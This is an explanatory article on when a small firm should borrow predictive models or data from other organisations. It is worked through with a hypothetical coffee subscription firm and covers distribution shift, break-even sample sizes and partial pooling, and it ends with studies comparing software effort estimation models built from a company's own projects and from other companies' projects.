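# When a model trained on many organisations' data works for a small firm

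## What a small firm borrows when it uses a model trained elsewhere

A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Lenders use such models to estimate who will fail to repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will come back within a month. A small organisation has few records of past cases, so it can try using records or finished models from other organisations. Computer scientists study this as transfer learning. Medical statisticians face the same problem whenever a hospital adopts another hospital's risk score.

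A hypothetical firm that sells coffee by subscription has 400 past customers, 40 of whom left within a year of signing up. It holds ten facts about each one, such as usual order size, number of complaints and discounts received. It wants to predict who will leave next so it can spend a small retention budget on the people most likely to go.

### Why forty departures are few

The firm is limited more by its 40 leavers than by the full 400, because a model can learn what leavers have in common only from leavers. For a yes-or-no outcome, statisticians count "events", meaning cases of the outcome they want to predict. An old rule of thumb requires ten events per predictor, which would let the firm use four of its ten facts. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes later revisions to the rule. Some researchers wanted 20 events per predictor, while others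 found five enough when the predictors overlap little and the method shrinks extreme estimates. According to the paper, all such rules oversimplify because they ignore how strongly the predictors are related to the outcome.

Flexible methods need more data. Logistic regression gives each fact a weight and adds up the results, while a random forest averages many decision trees and a neural network may have thousands of weights. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) reports a simulation that trained each method on larger and larger samples of patients, 100 times per size, and compared how well the models ranked those patients with how well they ranked new ones. For logistic regression, the gap nearly closed at roughly 20 to 50 events per predictor, but random forests still had a gap at more than 200 events per predictor. The forests ranked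 new patients about as well as logistic regression did, so the problem was mostly that they scored too well on their own training records, and a small firm is tempted to trust that score.

Coincidences in the data cause this. If five of the 40 customers who left happen to order decaf and pay by bank transfer, and no one who stayed does both, a flexible model can single out that group and give its members a probability of leaving near 1. A different 400 customers of the same firm would contain other coincidences and produce a different model.

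Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, measured how far predictions move for this reason. One of their cases, which is close to the coffee firm's position, had seven predictors and 752 heart attack patients, of whom 53 died within 30 days. They rebuilt each model many times on bootstrap samples, which are drawn from the original records with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others are left out. With a random forest on the software's default settings, predictions for a patient at 10% risk ranged from 0 to 50% across the rebuilds. Limiting the trees to three levels cut the average movement in predicted risk from 4.7 percentage points to 1.9, the same as for a regression that shrinks its weights towards zero. Even with that regression, predictions for a patient at 40% risk ranged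 from about 20% to 60%.

Overall accuracy does not show how much a person's estimated risk can change when a model is retrained on different data. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models 100 times on fresh simulated samples of 500 people. Logistic regression classified 73.4% of new people correctly and a two-layer neural network 73.0%. But for people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the estimates spread over 26 percentage points with logistic regression and 49 with the network. With 5,000 records, the spreads shrank to 8 and 15 points. About half of the simulated people had the outcome, so each sample of 500 contained about 250 events, six times as many as the coffee firm has.

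Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, conclude that it can be reasonable not to build a model when the dataset is small. The coffee firm has other options.

### What the firm can do instead

The target is the organisation whose cases a model has to predict, here the coffee firm. A source is any other organisation or dataset the model learns from. A local model learns only from the target's records, and everything above applies to it.

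The firm could take a model that someone else trained and apply it without further training. This is called zero-shot use, and it leaves the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, unchanged. It needs no local records, so the firm could have started with its first customer. Definitions of the term vary a little. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any model that works on a new table without further training, whereas *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for cases where the target site has supplied no records.

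Or the firm could adjust the outside model. The lightest adjustment, recalibration, moves the predicted probabilities to fit local outcomes and leaves the rest alone. Fine-tuning goes further. Someone first trains a model on large outside data, a stage called pretraining, and the firm then continues the training briefly on its own 400 records. An older method that Jiang and colleagues describe shows the idea in one line. The firm looks for the weights W that minimise

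ℓ(W) + ‖W − W′‖²,

where W′ stands for the outside model's weights and ℓ(W) for the error on the firm's own customers. The second term puts a price on every step away from the outside model, so the 40 leavers change a weight only where they give good evidence for changing it.

Finally, the firm could train on outside and local records together. A pooled model learns from the combined records of several sources, with or without those of the target (here, the firm). Its weakness is that the target's records may have little influence, since 400 records added to 40,000 make up only about one per cent of the total. Bayly and colleagues simulated four source sites with 1,500 people each and added 25 to 150 people from a fifth site, the target. Where the sites differed most, the pooled model's error, measured as the squared gap between predicted and true survival curves, reached 0.082 and barely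 changed as target records were added. The researchers also built an ensemble, a weighted average of many models that included a separate one for each site. They used the target's few records to set the weights, and the ensemble's error never rose above 0.035.

### Ranking customers and getting the probabilities right

The firm needs to compare these options on two measures, AUROC and calibration. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case (a customer who left) above a random negative one (a customer who stayed). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the customers it gives a 10% chance of leaving will leave.

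Five customers are enough to show the difference.

| Customer | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | left | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Karl | left | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mona | stayed | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Piet | stayed | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Rosa | stayed | 0.10 | 0.65 |

Two leavers and three stayers make six pairs of one leaver and one stayer. Model A gives the leaver the higher probability in every pair except Karl and Mona, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Model B puts the five people in the same order, so it has the same AUROC. But model A's probabilities add up to 2, the number who left, while model B's add up to 4. If the firm phones everyone above 0.6, it calls one person under model A and all five under model B.

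The same thing happened in a test of two heart-disease scores on two million British patients, which Van Calster and colleagues cite. The scores ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated score selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. The other score, which had the slightly higher AUROC, overestimated risk and selected 206.

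Neither score means much if it is calculated on the records the model learned from. In held-out testing, the firm sets some customers aside, trains the model on the rest, and then scores it on the customers it set aside. Jiang and colleagues describe a common split as 64% for training, 16% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. That would give the coffee firm 80 test customers, including about eight leavers.

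With only eight leavers, the score is unreliable. Cross-validation uses the records more fully. The firm divides its customers into, say, five groups, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. It then averages the five scores.

Both procedures assume that future customers will resemble past ones. In *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise standard practice for this assumption. The assumption is weaker still for a borrowed model, because even an excellent cross-validation score from the vendor measures performance on the vendor's customers, who may differ from the firm's.

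### How the outside customers may differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) separate three kinds in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, writing x for the facts about a case and y for its outcome.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the mix of cases. Suppose the coffee firm serves mostly offices and the outside model learned mostly from households. If an office and a household with the same recorded details are equally likely to leave, the damage is limited mostly to errors on kinds of customer that were rare in the training data.

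Label shift is a change in p(y), the overall share of positive cases. If 30% of the source's customers left in a year and 10% of the coffee firm's did, an unadjusted model would predict about 120 departures among the firm's 400 customers, when only 40 left. The model may still be good at ranking customers by their risk of leaving. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of antibiotic resistance with data from four academic health systems, found that resetting predictions to the local rate reduced calibration error most where that rate differed from the training data. But the researchers used the rate that later occurred at the test site, which a new user would have to estimate. With 40 departures among 400 customers, the coffee firm can estimate only that its true rate is probably between 7% and 13%.

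Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the same facts. Suppose the source's staff send discounts to customers who seem about to cancel, while the coffee firm sends them to its most loyal customers. Many discounts would then signal departure at the source but loyalty at the coffee firm, and training on more of the source's records would only reinforce the wrong association.

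A firm's own older records can act like data from another firm. Duan and colleagues describe a large American online retailer that trained a model of customer loss on people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the retailer launched a "buy one, get two free" offer; its earlier discounts had never exceeded 20%. Large discounts by email were associated with a higher chance of leaving among customers who joined before the change, but a lower chance among those who joined later. The mix of customers also changed. AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a method based on decision trees.

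*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) reports a harsher case, from three large employers on a Mexican hiring platform. New workers at all three answered the same 42 questions, and the employers recorded who was still there after 90 days. At least 85% of the time, each employer's own model ranked a worker who stayed above one who left, but it did no better than chance at the other two employers. In the middle of the range, higher scores for emotional control raised the predicted chance of staying at two employers and lowered it at the third. The employers hired for different work (logistics, coffee shops, clothing retail) and joined the platform at different times, so models may transfer better between more similar employers. But these were all low-skill service jobs, and a manager might well have thought them similar enough to share a model.

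Gardner and colleagues point out that real cases usually mix the three kinds of shift in unknown proportions. They assembled 15 prediction tasks in which the test cases came from a different group than the training cases. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point when predicting income in another region and by 34 points when predicting pupils' answers at other schools, with the other tasks in between. The loss was closely related to how much the outcome rate differed between the two groups. The researchers kept only tasks with a clear loss, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often borrowing goes wrong.

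### Different records under the same name

A fourth problem looks like a shift in customers but comes from how each firm defines a lost customer. The coffee firm counts customers as lost when they cancel. The retailer in Duan and colleagues' study counted customers as lost if they made no repeat purchase within 365 days. A subscriber who pauses deliveries for 13 months is lost by the retailer's rule but still a customer by the coffee firm's.

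Hospitals also have this problem. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) describes it as "different variables with the same name". Two hospitals that both use a standard list of laboratory codes may pick different codes for equivalent tests. A commercial model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, performed worse when outsiders evaluated it, partly because they defined sepsis more carefully. Such mismatches are tedious to find, but people can fix them, whereas they can't fix differences in how customers behave.

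It is hard to say how much clashing codes matter for pooling. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) compares separate models for seven hospital datasets with one model for all seven. Pooling helped more consistently when the models were given the records as text than when they relied on each dataset's codes, which fits the view that clashing codes make outside data less useful.

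### Varied sources or similar ones

The coffee firm has only 400 records of its own customers, too few to fit a model reliably, while the plentiful outside records describe other firms' customers. Outside data stops improving on a local model once the firm has enough records of its own. This number is called the break-even size, and there is a theoretical formula for it. Outside data can also make predictions for the firm worse, which researchers call negative transfer.

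The firm also has to decide what kind of outside data to look for. It can look for relevant sources, which closely resemble the target in their cases, definitions and outcomes. Jiang and colleagues give the example of house prices, where a model from a neighbouring area may help and one from a distant area may be hard to use at all. Or it can look for diverse data, from many sources that differ from one another, in the hope that some of them resemble the target or that whatever holds across all of them will also hold for the target.

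The simulation by Bayly and colleagues suggests that a few local records can be enough to identify which sources are similar to the target. Only two of its four sources resembled the target. As the difference between the similar and dissimilar sources grew, the ensemble gave more weight to the similar ones, even with only 25 target records. At a moderate difference, its error with those 25 records was 0.016, against 0.028 for a model of the target's records alone. With 150 records, the errors were closer, at 0.006 and 0.008. Without target records, the ensemble could not identify the similar sources, and at the largest difference its error was 0.103, against 0.080 for plain pooling.

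## What theory says about learning from many sources

The break-even size is easiest to derive when the model is a single number. Suppose the coffee firm wants to know what its average customer spends in a month. Spending differs between customers, with a standard deviation s of $10. The firm can only average the spending of the n customers it has had, and a different n customers would have given a different average. The expected squared error of this average is s²/n, which is 10 squared dollars with ten customers and 1 with a hundred. With ten customers, then, the average is typically off by about $3.

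A much larger subscription firm publishes its own average. It has so many customers that luck hardly affects the figure, but its customers really do spend a different amount, and the gap d is $2. If the coffee firm adopts that figure, its squared error is d², or 4, and it stays at 4 however many customers the large firm adds. The coffee firm's own average is better as soon as s²/n falls below d², which means

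n > s²/d².

With s = 10 and d = 2, the break-even size is 25 customers. A gap of $1 would raise it to 100, and a gap of $5 would lower it to 4.

The same formula works for the share of customers who leave, because a yes-or-no outcome also has a standard deviation. If 10% of the firm's customers leave, it is 0.3. Against a source where 30% leave, the break-even size is 0.3²/0.2², or 2.25 customers, so three of the firm's own customers give a better estimate of its rate than the source does, though still a poor one. Against a source where 12% leave, the break-even size is 225 customers.

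A predictive model has many parameters to estimate, and each one adds noise. Chakraborty and Maity (2026) give the general form in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*. With q parameters, the local squared error is about q times s²/n, while the penalty for using the source is still the squared distance between the two sets of parameters. If that total distance stays at $2, the two errors are equal at about 250 records for a model with ten parameters, compared with 25 for one parameter. Nobody knows the distance for a real model beforehand, so researchers find break-even sizes for hospital models by experiment.

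### Mixing the firm's own records with the source

The firm can also give its own average a weight w and the source's average the remaining 1 − w. The expected squared error is then

w²s²/n + (1 − w)²d².

The error is smallest when w = n/(n + s²/d²), where s²/d² is the break-even size of 25 customers. In this best mixture, the source counts as 25 extra customers of the firm's own, and the error is s²/(n + 25).

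| Own customers | Own average | Source's average | Best mixture | Weight on own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 2.86 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

In every row, the mixture does better than either of the estimates it combines, even past the break-even size. But its gain over the firm's own average shrinks from 71% at ten customers to 6% at 400.

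These errors apply when the firm knows the gap, d. Suppose it has ten customers, guesses a gap of $2 and therefore gives its own average a weight of 0.29. If the gap is really $6, the mixture's squared error is 19.2, against 10 for the firm's own average, which is negative transfer. The mixture is better only if the true gap is below about $4.24. The firm can't estimate the gap precisely from ten customers, because their average is typically off by about $3, more than the $2 gap it is trying to detect.

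### Many different firms or a few similar ones

With several sources, the firm can learn something about how much firms differ. Suppose that each firm's true average lies around a common level with a standard deviation of t, and that the coffee firm is one more firm of this kind. It borrows the plain average of K firms with m customers each. The coffee firm's own distance from the common level adds t² to the expected squared error. The K firms don't centre exactly on that level either, which adds t²/K, and the luck of which customers they happened to have adds s²/(Km). Altogether the borrowed average misses by

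t²(1 + 1/K) + s²/(Km).

In the table, s is always 10, and t is 2 for the varied firms and 1 for the similar ones. The last two columns show the error after the firm mixes the borrowed average with data from its own customers in the best proportion.

| Outside data | Borrowed average alone | Own customers needed to match it | Mixed with 10 own customers | Mixed with 100 own customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
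| None | – | – | 10 | 1 |
| 3 varied firms, 1,000 records each | 5.37 | 19 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| 100 varied firms, 30 records each | 4.07 | 25 | 2.89 | 0.80 |
| 5 similar firms, 30 records each | 1.87 | 54 | 1.57 | 0.65 |
| 1 similar firm, 30 records | 5.33 | 19 | 3.48 | 0.84 |

The three large firms together supply 3,000 records, as do the hundred small ones. The hundred small firms give a lower error because three firms can easily all be high spenders by chance, and adding customers from the same three won't correct that. Cutting each large firm's records from 1,000 to 100 would raise the error only from 5.37 to 5.67.

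Adding firms soon stops helping, though. Even data from a million varied firms would leave an error of 4, because it would give a very precise estimate of the common level, and the coffee firm isn't at that level. However much data the other firms hold, it is no more useful than data from s²/t², or 25, of the coffee firm's own customers.

Training on five similar firms gives an error of 1.87 with only 150 records in total, because the error that no amount of data removes is now 1. Training on a single similar firm with 30 records does no better than training on the three varied, very large firms. Its error is 5.33, of which 3.33 comes from having so few records. With 1,000 records, the error would be 2.1.

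The five similar firms do better here partly because the comparison assumes that the coffee firm knows in advance which firms are similar to it in the quantity it wants to predict. The result for the varied firms also assumes that the coffee firm comes from the same population as they do, but a vendor's customers are rarely a random sample of the firms that might buy its model. If all hundred firms are American and the coffee firm sells in a country where people spend $5 more on coffee, the gap adds 25 to the squared error, and having a hundred firms does not reduce it.

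### Partial pooling

Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, sets each firm's estimate between its own average (no pooling) and the average across all firms (complete pooling). A firm with n records gives its own average the weight n/(n + s²/t²), where s is the standard deviation of records within a firm and t is the standard deviation of the true averages across firms. If s is 10 and t is 2, a firm with ten records gives its own average a weight of 0.29, and a firm with 400 gives it 0.94. Nobody has to decide which firms are "small", because the weight changes smoothly with the number of records.

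It does require a value for t, which can be estimated from the data when there are many firms. If each firm has 30 customers, the firms' observed averages vary because of real differences (t², or 4) and luck (s²/30, or 3.33), so their variance should be near 7.33. An analyst who knows s can subtract s²/30 from the observed variance and take the square root to estimate t. This works tolerably well with a hundred firms, but with three the estimate is so rough that the weights are close to guesses.

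The same idea extends from averages to whole models. The fine-tuning formula that puts a price on every step away from the outside model's weights is a form of partial pooling. For a single average b and a source's average a, it amounts to choosing the b that minimises

Σ(yᵢ − b)² + 25(b − a)²,

where the yᵢ are the amounts the firm's customers spend. The answer is exactly the mixture above, with the source standing in for 25 customers. Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, use a penalty of this kind with several outside models at once. In its simplest version, it pulls the firm's weights towards the average of the outside models' weights, and one number controls how hard it pulls.

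### A bound on the error of a borrowed model

For a yes-or-no prediction, the error is the share of cases a rule gets wrong, and the gap between two firms is no longer one number. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule h from a source can do at the target:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · divergence + λ.

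The source error is the share of the source's own cases that h gets wrong. The source's owner can measure it, and it is the figure a vendor would advertise.

The divergence measures the differences between the two sets of cases that the type of model in use can detect. Any two rules the method could produce, such as two logistic regressions on the same ten facts, may disagree about some share of the source's customers and a different share of the target's. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those shares over all pairs of rules. It doesn't depend on outcomes, so it can be estimated from unlabelled records. In practice, an analyst mixes the two firms' records and trains a model to guess which firm each one came from. If its guesses are little better than chance, the divergence is probably small.

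The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule of this kind can have. If λ is large, no such rule works at both firms, as when discounts have opposite meanings at the coffee firm and the source.

The proof compares h with that best joint rule, h*. At the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate at the target is at most their rate at the source plus half the divergence. At the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors at the source and the target.

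Suppose the coffee firm's vendor reports an 8% source error, half the divergence is 0.15 and λ is 0.05. The vendor's rule will then be wrong about at most 28% of the firm's customers. Simply predicting that nobody will leave would be wrong about only 10% of them, so the guarantee is useless as a forecast. The true error could be 9%, because the bound assumes the worst pair of rules and the worst placement of errors.

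Ben-David and colleagues met the same problem in their test, which sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. The target was clothing reviews, and the sources were reviews of books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics. With 1,600 labelled reviews per product type, they judged that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. But more distant sources did produce higher errors, so the estimated distance was useful for comparing sources.

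They also extended the bound to training on source and target records together, with adjustable weights. This gives another break-even size, the model's complexity divided by the square of the total gap, which corresponds to s²/d² in the earlier setting. With values close to those of the review data (a complexity of 1,601 and a gap of 0.715), the break-even size is about 3,130 target records. Beyond that, the bound is lowest with no source data. The mixture of averages had no such cut-off because the error from the gap grew with the square of the source's weight, so a very small weight added almost no error. In the bound, this error grows in proportion to the weight.

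The theory also supports using varied sources when a blend of them resembles the target firm more closely than any single source does. If one source serves only households and another only offices, neither resembles a coffee firm that serves both, but a weighted blend of the two might. Ben-David and colleagues proved a version of the error bound that uses the divergence between the blend and the target, and it can be much tighter than one that measures each source separately. For the bound to be useful, a single rule must work well on both the blend and the target. Weighting records unequally also makes the estimate less steady, so some of the benefit of the data is lost.

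### Why the firm needs some outcomes of its own

The divergence can be estimated without outcomes from the target. However, *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that adaptation can fail even when the two sets of cases have no measurable divergence, and that measuring the remaining term, λ, usually takes labelled target data. A firm with enough outcomes to estimate λ accurately would have enough to train its own model. For the reviews, the researchers assumed that λ was negligible, which is reasonable because words like "terrible" express a complaint whether the product is a book or a blender.

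*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of a rule that fails at the target even though the source and target cases look almost the same. The cases lie along a line at tiny, equal steps, alternating between source and target, so the divergence between the two sets is as small as the step. Every source case is negative and every target case is positive, so a rule that calls everything negative is perfect at the source and wrong for every target case. In the same way, two firms could have customers with almost the same spending, but all the customers of one stay and all the customers of the other leave.

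The example even satisfies covariate shift, the condition that source and target cases with the same facts have the same chance of a positive outcome, because no position on the line holds both a source case and a target case. With ten facts per customer, several of them amounts of money, two firms will seldom have customers with identical records. The condition then guarantees little unless similar customers also have similar chances of a positive outcome.

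The paper then proves that without target outcomes, no algorithm can guarantee success if the only assumptions are covariate shift and either a small divergence or the existence of a good joint rule. A popular remedy, which gives more weight to the source records that most resemble the target's cases, can help greatly in one task and do serious damage in another that looks the same in the available data. A firm that has just opened has no outcomes yet, so it has to assume that λ is small. The coffee firm has 400 outcomes, which are enough to expose a rule that is badly wrong but not to estimate λ precisely.

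### How much to take from each source

A firm that does have some outcomes can ask how many source records to add to them. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Data Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, answer this for pooled training in which every record counts equally. Adding source records reduces the noise and increases the bias. If the firm has n records and the break-even size is s²/d², their formula comes down to a simple rule for one source and one parameter. When n is at most half the break-even size, the firm should take everything the source has. Above that, the best number of source records is

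n / (2n·d²/s² − 1),

or the whole source if it has fewer.

With ten of its own customers and a break-even size of 25, the coffee firm should therefore take all the large firm's records. With 100 customers, it should take only about 14 records, which lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.94. Keeping all the large firm's records and giving them a small combined weight lowers the error further, to 0.80. Limiting the number of records saves computing time but loses information that weighting would keep.

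With several sources, the bias in the formula depends on the blend of their parameters, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If one source's customers spend $2 more than the small firm's and another's spend $2 less, the two sources together are as good as one with no gap.

Zhang and colleagues tested an algorithm based on this theory in image recognition, with ten labelled images per category from the target. The larger collection, DomainNet, holds 586,575 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs and sketches. A model trained on the target's images alone got 16.7% right, and the best single source raised this to 48.0%. Adding all the sources gave 54.3%, and using the quantities the algorithm chose gave 55.8% with 47.85% fewer samples. On a smaller collection, choosing the quantities added 1.0 point. Most of the gain over the best single source came from using many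 sources, and choosing the quantities mainly saved computing. Images share edges and shapes across styles, but business records may have less in common.

### The cost of not knowing which sources are similar

The formulas so far assume that the firm knows how far away each source is. To measure how much this knowledge matters, Chakraborty and Maity compare the best method that lacks it with an ideal method that has it, taking the ratio of their errors in the worst case.

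With one source, the ratio stays close to 1, apart from slowly growing logarithmic factors. The firm only has to check whether the source's estimate is compatible with its own. A wrong decision does little harm, because a source that the firm can't distinguish from the truth using its own data is also close enough to be useful.

Two sources are harder. Suppose two large firms have almost exactly known averages of $50 and $53, and the coffee firm's true average equals one of them. If the coffee firm knew which, its error would be almost zero. Otherwise it has to decide from its own ten customers, whose average is typically off by $3, and it will pick the wrong firm about a third of the time. More records from the two large firms would make their averages more exact but wouldn't help the coffee firm choose. Chakraborty and Maity prove that for a fixed number of sources, two or more, with m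 records each, the ratio grows like m/(qn), where n is the number of local records and q the number of parameters. With 400 local records and ten parameters, the ratio starts to grow once the sources have more than roughly 4,000 records each. With many sources, the ratio also rises with the number of sources, because there are more combinations to choose from.

If the firm can rank the sources from most to least similar, the penalty for not knowing how similar they are shrinks to a logarithmic factor. The method adds sources in that order and stops when the new estimate conflicts with the earlier ones, so it depends on the ranking being right. A manager may know, for example, that other food subscriptions resemble the business more than phone contracts do, which 400 records may not show. It also helps if the sources fall into a few groups, or if the unsuitable ones are so different that a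 simple test can identify them.

Measured similarity can be used in place of a manager's knowledge, with mixed success. In *Beyond Non-IID*, Xie, Su and Mi (2026) studied federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without handing over their records. They chose sources by comparing each one's mix of image categories with the target's. When some sources held only the target's categories and the others held none of them, the method increasingly picked the matching group. When the mixes partly overlapped, similarity was a weaker guide. Their alternative checks the model on a small sample of target data, with and without each source's contribution. It beat the other selection methods they tried, in tests on one collection of small photographs.

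### Several pretrained models instead of one

A small firm is often offered finished models without the records they were trained on. Boharon and Dar studied this case for linear regression, assuming that each pretrained model's weights equal a transformed version of the target's true weights plus random error. They compared learning with these models to ridge regression, which uses only the target's records and shrinks the weights towards zero.

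A single pretrained model can easily make the target's model worse, because its errors are fixed and the penalty pulls the target's weights towards them. Several models can help even when each would hurt on its own, because their errors differ and partly cancel in the average. Suppose each model learned from comfortably more records than it has weights, and its weights correspond directly to the target's. To beat ridge regression, a single model's error then has to be smaller than the overall size of the target's true weights. With m models, each one's error can be up to m times that size.

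In their simulations, two or three models did far better than one, but 20 did only slightly better than ten. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. One shared error appears when the models have more weights than training records. The usual fitting method then makes the weights too small. With 1,000 weights and 500 records, for example, the fitted weights are on average half their true size. Adding more models doesn't remove this error. Boharon and Dar correct it with a scaling factor, which a firm that doesn't know the size of the original training sets can choose using held-out records. The correction adds noise, so in this example it could improve results only with more than three models.

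With the correction, the error in Boharon and Dar's theory can fall to the lowest possible level as the number of models grows, whereas the average of a million varied firms still missed the coffee firm by t². The results differ because they make different assumptions about the target. In the simplest version of Boharon and Dar's setting, the sources scatter around the target, so their average gets closer to it as sources are added. In the coffee example, the target is one more firm scattered around a common level. A firm that is typical of its trade is closer to Boharon and Dar's case, while an unusual firm will still face the limit in the coffee example however many models it combines.

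## Software companies: predicting project effort from other companies' projects

Researchers have compared local and pooled models on software companies' records since 1999. A company that bids for a contract has to estimate how many hours of work the project will take. An effort model makes this estimate from finished projects, using facts such as the software's size, type and programming language. Size can be measured in lines of code or in function points, which count what the software does for its users, such as accepting an order or printing a report, and give complex items more weight.

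Many effort models have the form

effort = a × size^b,

with further factors for things like the language. If b is 1, twice the size takes twice the hours. The constant a reflects productivity, which can differ a lot between companies that do similar work. A pooled model may therefore have the right b and still be badly wrong for one company.

### Why companies shared their records

Each finished project is only one record, so a company that finishes six projects a year needs almost seven years to collect 40 records. By then it may have changed its technology, and its oldest projects may no longer resemble its current ones, as Mendes and Kitchenham point out in *Further Comparison of Cross-company and Within-company Effort Estimation Models for Web Applications*. Minku and Yao (2014) add in *How to Make Best Use of Cross-Company Data in Software Effort Estimation?* that a company can often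 collect a project's features easily, but working out the true number of hours can take a lot of staff time.

Ready-made formulas were a poor substitute. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1998), in *An Assessment and Comparison of Common Software Cost Estimation Modeling Techniques*, describe a test of four such formulas on 15 business projects, in which the average error ranged from 85% to 772% of the true effort. In 1990 another group of researchers recommended that companies build models only from their own data, but Kitchenham, Mendes and Travassos, in *Protocol for Systematic Review of Within- and Cross-Company Estimation Models*, point out that a company may not be able to collect enough.

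Shared databases offered a way round this. In Finland, companies bought a software tool that included the database and paid an annual fee, which fell with each project they contributed. They all used the same tool and definitions, and the operators contacted each contributor to check the figures. The database held 206 projects from 26 companies when Briand and colleagues studied it. Tukutuku, an international database of web projects, took what companies volunteered and had no such checks. Companies had kept no timesheets for 12 of its first 67 projects. Companies usually choose which projects to submit, so these databases are not random samples. Mendes and Kitchenham warn that a larger database doesn't correct for that.

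### The European Space Agency's database

Maxwell, Van Wassenhove and Dutta (1999) made the earliest direct comparison in *Performance Evaluation of General and Company Specific Models in Software Development Effort*, using 108 space, military and industrial projects from 37 companies in eight European countries. They set aside nine of the 29 projects from a single company for testing and built a local model from the other 20, with size, programming language and year as predictors. They built the pooled model from other companies' projects, with size, language, type of application and required reliability as predictors.

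According to the data sheet that Kitchenham and colleagues compiled on this study, the pooled model produced estimates for only four of the nine test projects and the local model for six, presumably because the other projects' records lacked data the model needed.

| | Pooled model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Test projects with an estimate | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Average error, as a share of true effort | 36% | 65% |
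| Estimates within 25% of true effort | 1 | 3 |
| Correlation with true effort | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The pooled model has the smaller average error, but the two averages cover different projects. Percentage errors also favour low estimates, because an estimate that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. The local model's estimates rose and fell with the true effort, with a correlation of 0.96, even though some were far off. With six projects, however, one very large project can produce a high correlation almost by itself.

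Maxwell and colleagues concluded that the local model was more accurate, but that a company without the data to build one would probably do better with the pooled model than with guesswork. In the plan for their review, Kitchenham and colleagues listed the study as inconclusive and noted that it did not formally test the difference. Their classification seems right for a comparison of four estimates with six.

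### A bank and a web developer

Briand and colleagues had more data, because one bank had supplied 63 projects to the Finnish database. They estimated the effort for each of the bank's projects using either its other projects or other companies' projects. With regression, the median error was 41% using the bank's own data and 47% using the other companies' data. With decision trees, it was 46% for both. No method showed a statistically significant difference. The bank's projects had much the same mix of application types and computers as the rest of the database, so the outside data was highly relevant. But Briand and colleagues considered all the models far from good enough for real cost estimates.

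The web developer that Mendes and Kitchenham studied had 14 projects in Tukutuku. They took between 7 and 178 hours each, and half took less than 26. The local model was

hours = 11.6 + 37.4 × H + 3.2 × L,

where H is the number of adapted functions that take a lot of work and L the number that take little. The pooled model, built from 53 projects of other companies, was

hours = 8.68 × pages^0.456 × (F + 1)^0.501 × e^(0.241 × team),

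where F counts all high-effort functions, new or adapted, and team is the number of people. Take a website with 25 pages, two developers, one adapted high-effort function and five adapted low-effort ones. The local model gives 65 hours and the pooled model 86. If the client wants five more low-effort functions, the local estimate rises by 16 hours and the pooled estimate doesn't change. The firm apparently did much of its work by adapting existing functions, and the pooled model had no term for the small ones.

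| Way of estimating the 14 projects | Average error in hours | Average error in % |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | 11.2 | 38 |
| Pooled model | 55.4 | 230 |
| Pooled model, with predictors chosen from all 67 projects | 25.3 | 93 |
| The firm's median of 25.5 hours for every project | 30.3 | 82 |

Estimating 25.5 hours for every project was more accurate than using the pooled model. For the third row, Mendes and Kitchenham chose the predictors using all 67 projects, including the firm's 14, and then fitted the weights without the firm's projects. This small use of local data more than halved the error. They concluded that a company should use a pooled model only if the database has strict quality control and the company has already contributed projects to it.

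The local model also did badly on the other 53 projects. Only 3.8% of its estimates came within 25% of the true effort.

### What the reviews found

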